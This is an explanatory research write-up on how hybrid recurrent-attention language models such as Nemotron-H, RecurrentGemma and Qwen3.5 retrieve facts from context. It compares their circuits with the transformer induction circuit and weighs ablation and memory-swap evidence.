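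The exchange rarely changed the model's first choice, because the last attention layer had already put the garden well ahead. When the researchers skipped that layer's update at the final token, the altered memory raised the share of stories in which the kitchen ranked first by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H-8B, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

These layers contribute little to normal accuracy. Replacing the outputs of all five in Nemotron-H-8B with their averages from other prompts lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points.

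### Where the memory had no effect

A null result is easiest to explain in RecurrentGemma-9B. Mamba-2 stores values under keys in a matrix, but RecurrentGemma's recurrent layers keep a vector that they update entry by entry, so they can't directly look up a key such as "Alice".

The other two null results are harder to explain, because Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 do have Mamba-2 memories. Kale and colleagues confirmed that the replacement memories were in place, which rules out a failed intervention. Training data doesn't explain why some models use their memories and others don't, because NVIDIA produced Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling the 12B model, and only the 9B model uses its memory.

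Among the six Mamba-2 hybrids, the effect tends to be smaller in models that answer more questions correctly. Perhaps better models complete the lookup in their attention layers, so the last layers have nothing to add. Six models are too few to establish this, and within Nemotron-H-8B the effect was no smaller on stories where it answered correctly.

The effect also depends strongly on what the model has to retrieve. When room numbers replaced places, the exchange had no effect in Nemotron-H-8B, although the model answered more of these questions correctly. Numbers take several tokens in that model, so the researchers also tried single-token numbers and number words such as "seven", but the exchange changed the odds by factors of only 1.01 and 1.04. In Granite-4.0-H-Small, the factor was 1.07 for ordinary room numbers and 1.7 for places. The length of the answer therefore doesn't explain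 the failure, and the cause is unknown.

The panel also leaves out hybrids that could not do the task. Granite-4.0-H-Micro, which supplied some of the clearest evidence that recurrent layers carry the key, fell below the researchers' 60% accuracy cutoff for the memory test. Even for the models that passed, the evidence comes from short, generated lists of facts.

### Comparison with the induction circuit

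The attention readers in both studies correspond to the induction head because they match a query with stored information and retrieve what goes with it. The earlier steps differ more.

| Step | Transformer induction circuit | Dictionary lookup in Qwen3.5 and Granite | Two-step questions in alternating hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the key to look for | The current token | Address block | Recurrent layers, probably after a first lookup by attention |
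| Attach each value to its key | Previous-token head | Not identified | Not identified |
| Match and retrieve | Induction head | Attention reader | Attention heads, sometimes also later recurrent layers |

The Address block resembles a previous-token head in that it brings information from a nearby token to the position where the model uses it. But as Olsson and colleagues describe, the previous-token head contributes to the induction head's keys, which is called K-composition. The Address block instead contributes to the query, which is called Q-composition. The position trick in GPT-2 also uses Q-composition, and its first step is what *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls a "duplicate token" head.

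Plain induction needs no Address block because the current token is already the key. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, are a closer parallel. A hidden token, like the last token of a dictionary prompt, can't serve as a query by itself. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that in these models the same early head, which attends to a neighbouring token, helps build both the query at the hidden position and the key at the answer's position.

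Ordinary transformers also have queries that can be moved between prompts. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads whose queries encode a condition for selecting items from a list. The condition still worked after they moved it to another list, even one in another language. The new finding from the hybrid experiments is that a recurrent layer can build such a query.

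Neither hybrid study identifies the step that attaches each value to its key. In Qwen3.5-9B, this step can happen after the Encode block, and no single one of the three recurrent blocks between the Encode and Address blocks is essential. Removing any one of the three still left the reader's attention to the right entry at 0.53 to 0.73, down from 0.83. The attention layers between these blocks could also attach values to keys.

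Short convolutions are another candidate. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) notes that they help produce the queries, keys and values of Qwen3.5's recurrent layers. In "mango=wood", "mango" is close enough to "wood" for a convolution to connect them. But Zeng and colleagues did not intervene on the convolutions. They also measured the reader's attention to whole entries, which doesn't show whether it attends specifically to "wood", as an induction head would.

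The third prompt format makes a standard induction circuit impossible. In "iron is the value of elder", the model reads "iron" before "elder", so no layer can store the key at the value's position. Some component has to carry "iron" forward to "elder" or a later token, as a gather head does, or the model has to use more than one lookup. The Address block worked equally well in this format, which suggests the block doesn't depend on how the model connects keys and values.

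The memory test shows that some recurrent layers hold places in a form that a person's name can retrieve, but not which component put them into that form. To find out, researchers could transplant vectors at the positions of the stored values, or replace the convolutions' contributions from one distance at a time, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did in Mamba-370M.

### Does retrieval depend exclusively on attention?

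Michalak and Abreu concluded from their ablations that recurrent layers in hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval. That conclusion is too strong even for RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the three models they tested. Replacing the output of a single recurrent layer in that model weakened the lookup for Alice and created part of the lookup for Bob. Turning off attention couldn't have revealed this contribution, because a query has no effect when no attention layer is left to use it.

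The evidence is much stronger for their narrower finding that the final lookup needs attention. Attention performed most of the conversion in every alternating hybrid, and rewriting RecurrentGemma-9B's last recurrent memories had no effect. In the four hybrids where rewriting had an effect, the effect was usually too small to change the answer.

In the dictionary experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, hybrids retrieved values only from the attention memory, which fits this division of labor. The recurrent layers still processed the question, so an Address block could pick up the queried key there. The zero scores with recurrent memory alone also don't contradict the memory-rewriting test. An accuracy score would not show a shift in odds that leaves the model's first choice unchanged, and Qwen3.5 ends with an attention layer, so it has no later recurrent layers that could retrieve a value.

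Another of their tests suggests why recurrent memory works poorly as a lookup table. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", models with only the recurrent memory often incorrectly identified "sunlight" as a word from the list. This error was much less common when only "sun" or only "light" had appeared in the listed words. The memory apparently retained the word parts but not which ones belonged together.

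All these tests measure retrieval of exact items from short texts. Allen-Zhu argues that recurrent layers handle knowledge and very short contexts well, but that recall from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. The recurrent memory seems to matter more for questions that involve more than copying. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 with only the attention memory kept 63% of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text, but 46% when it did not.
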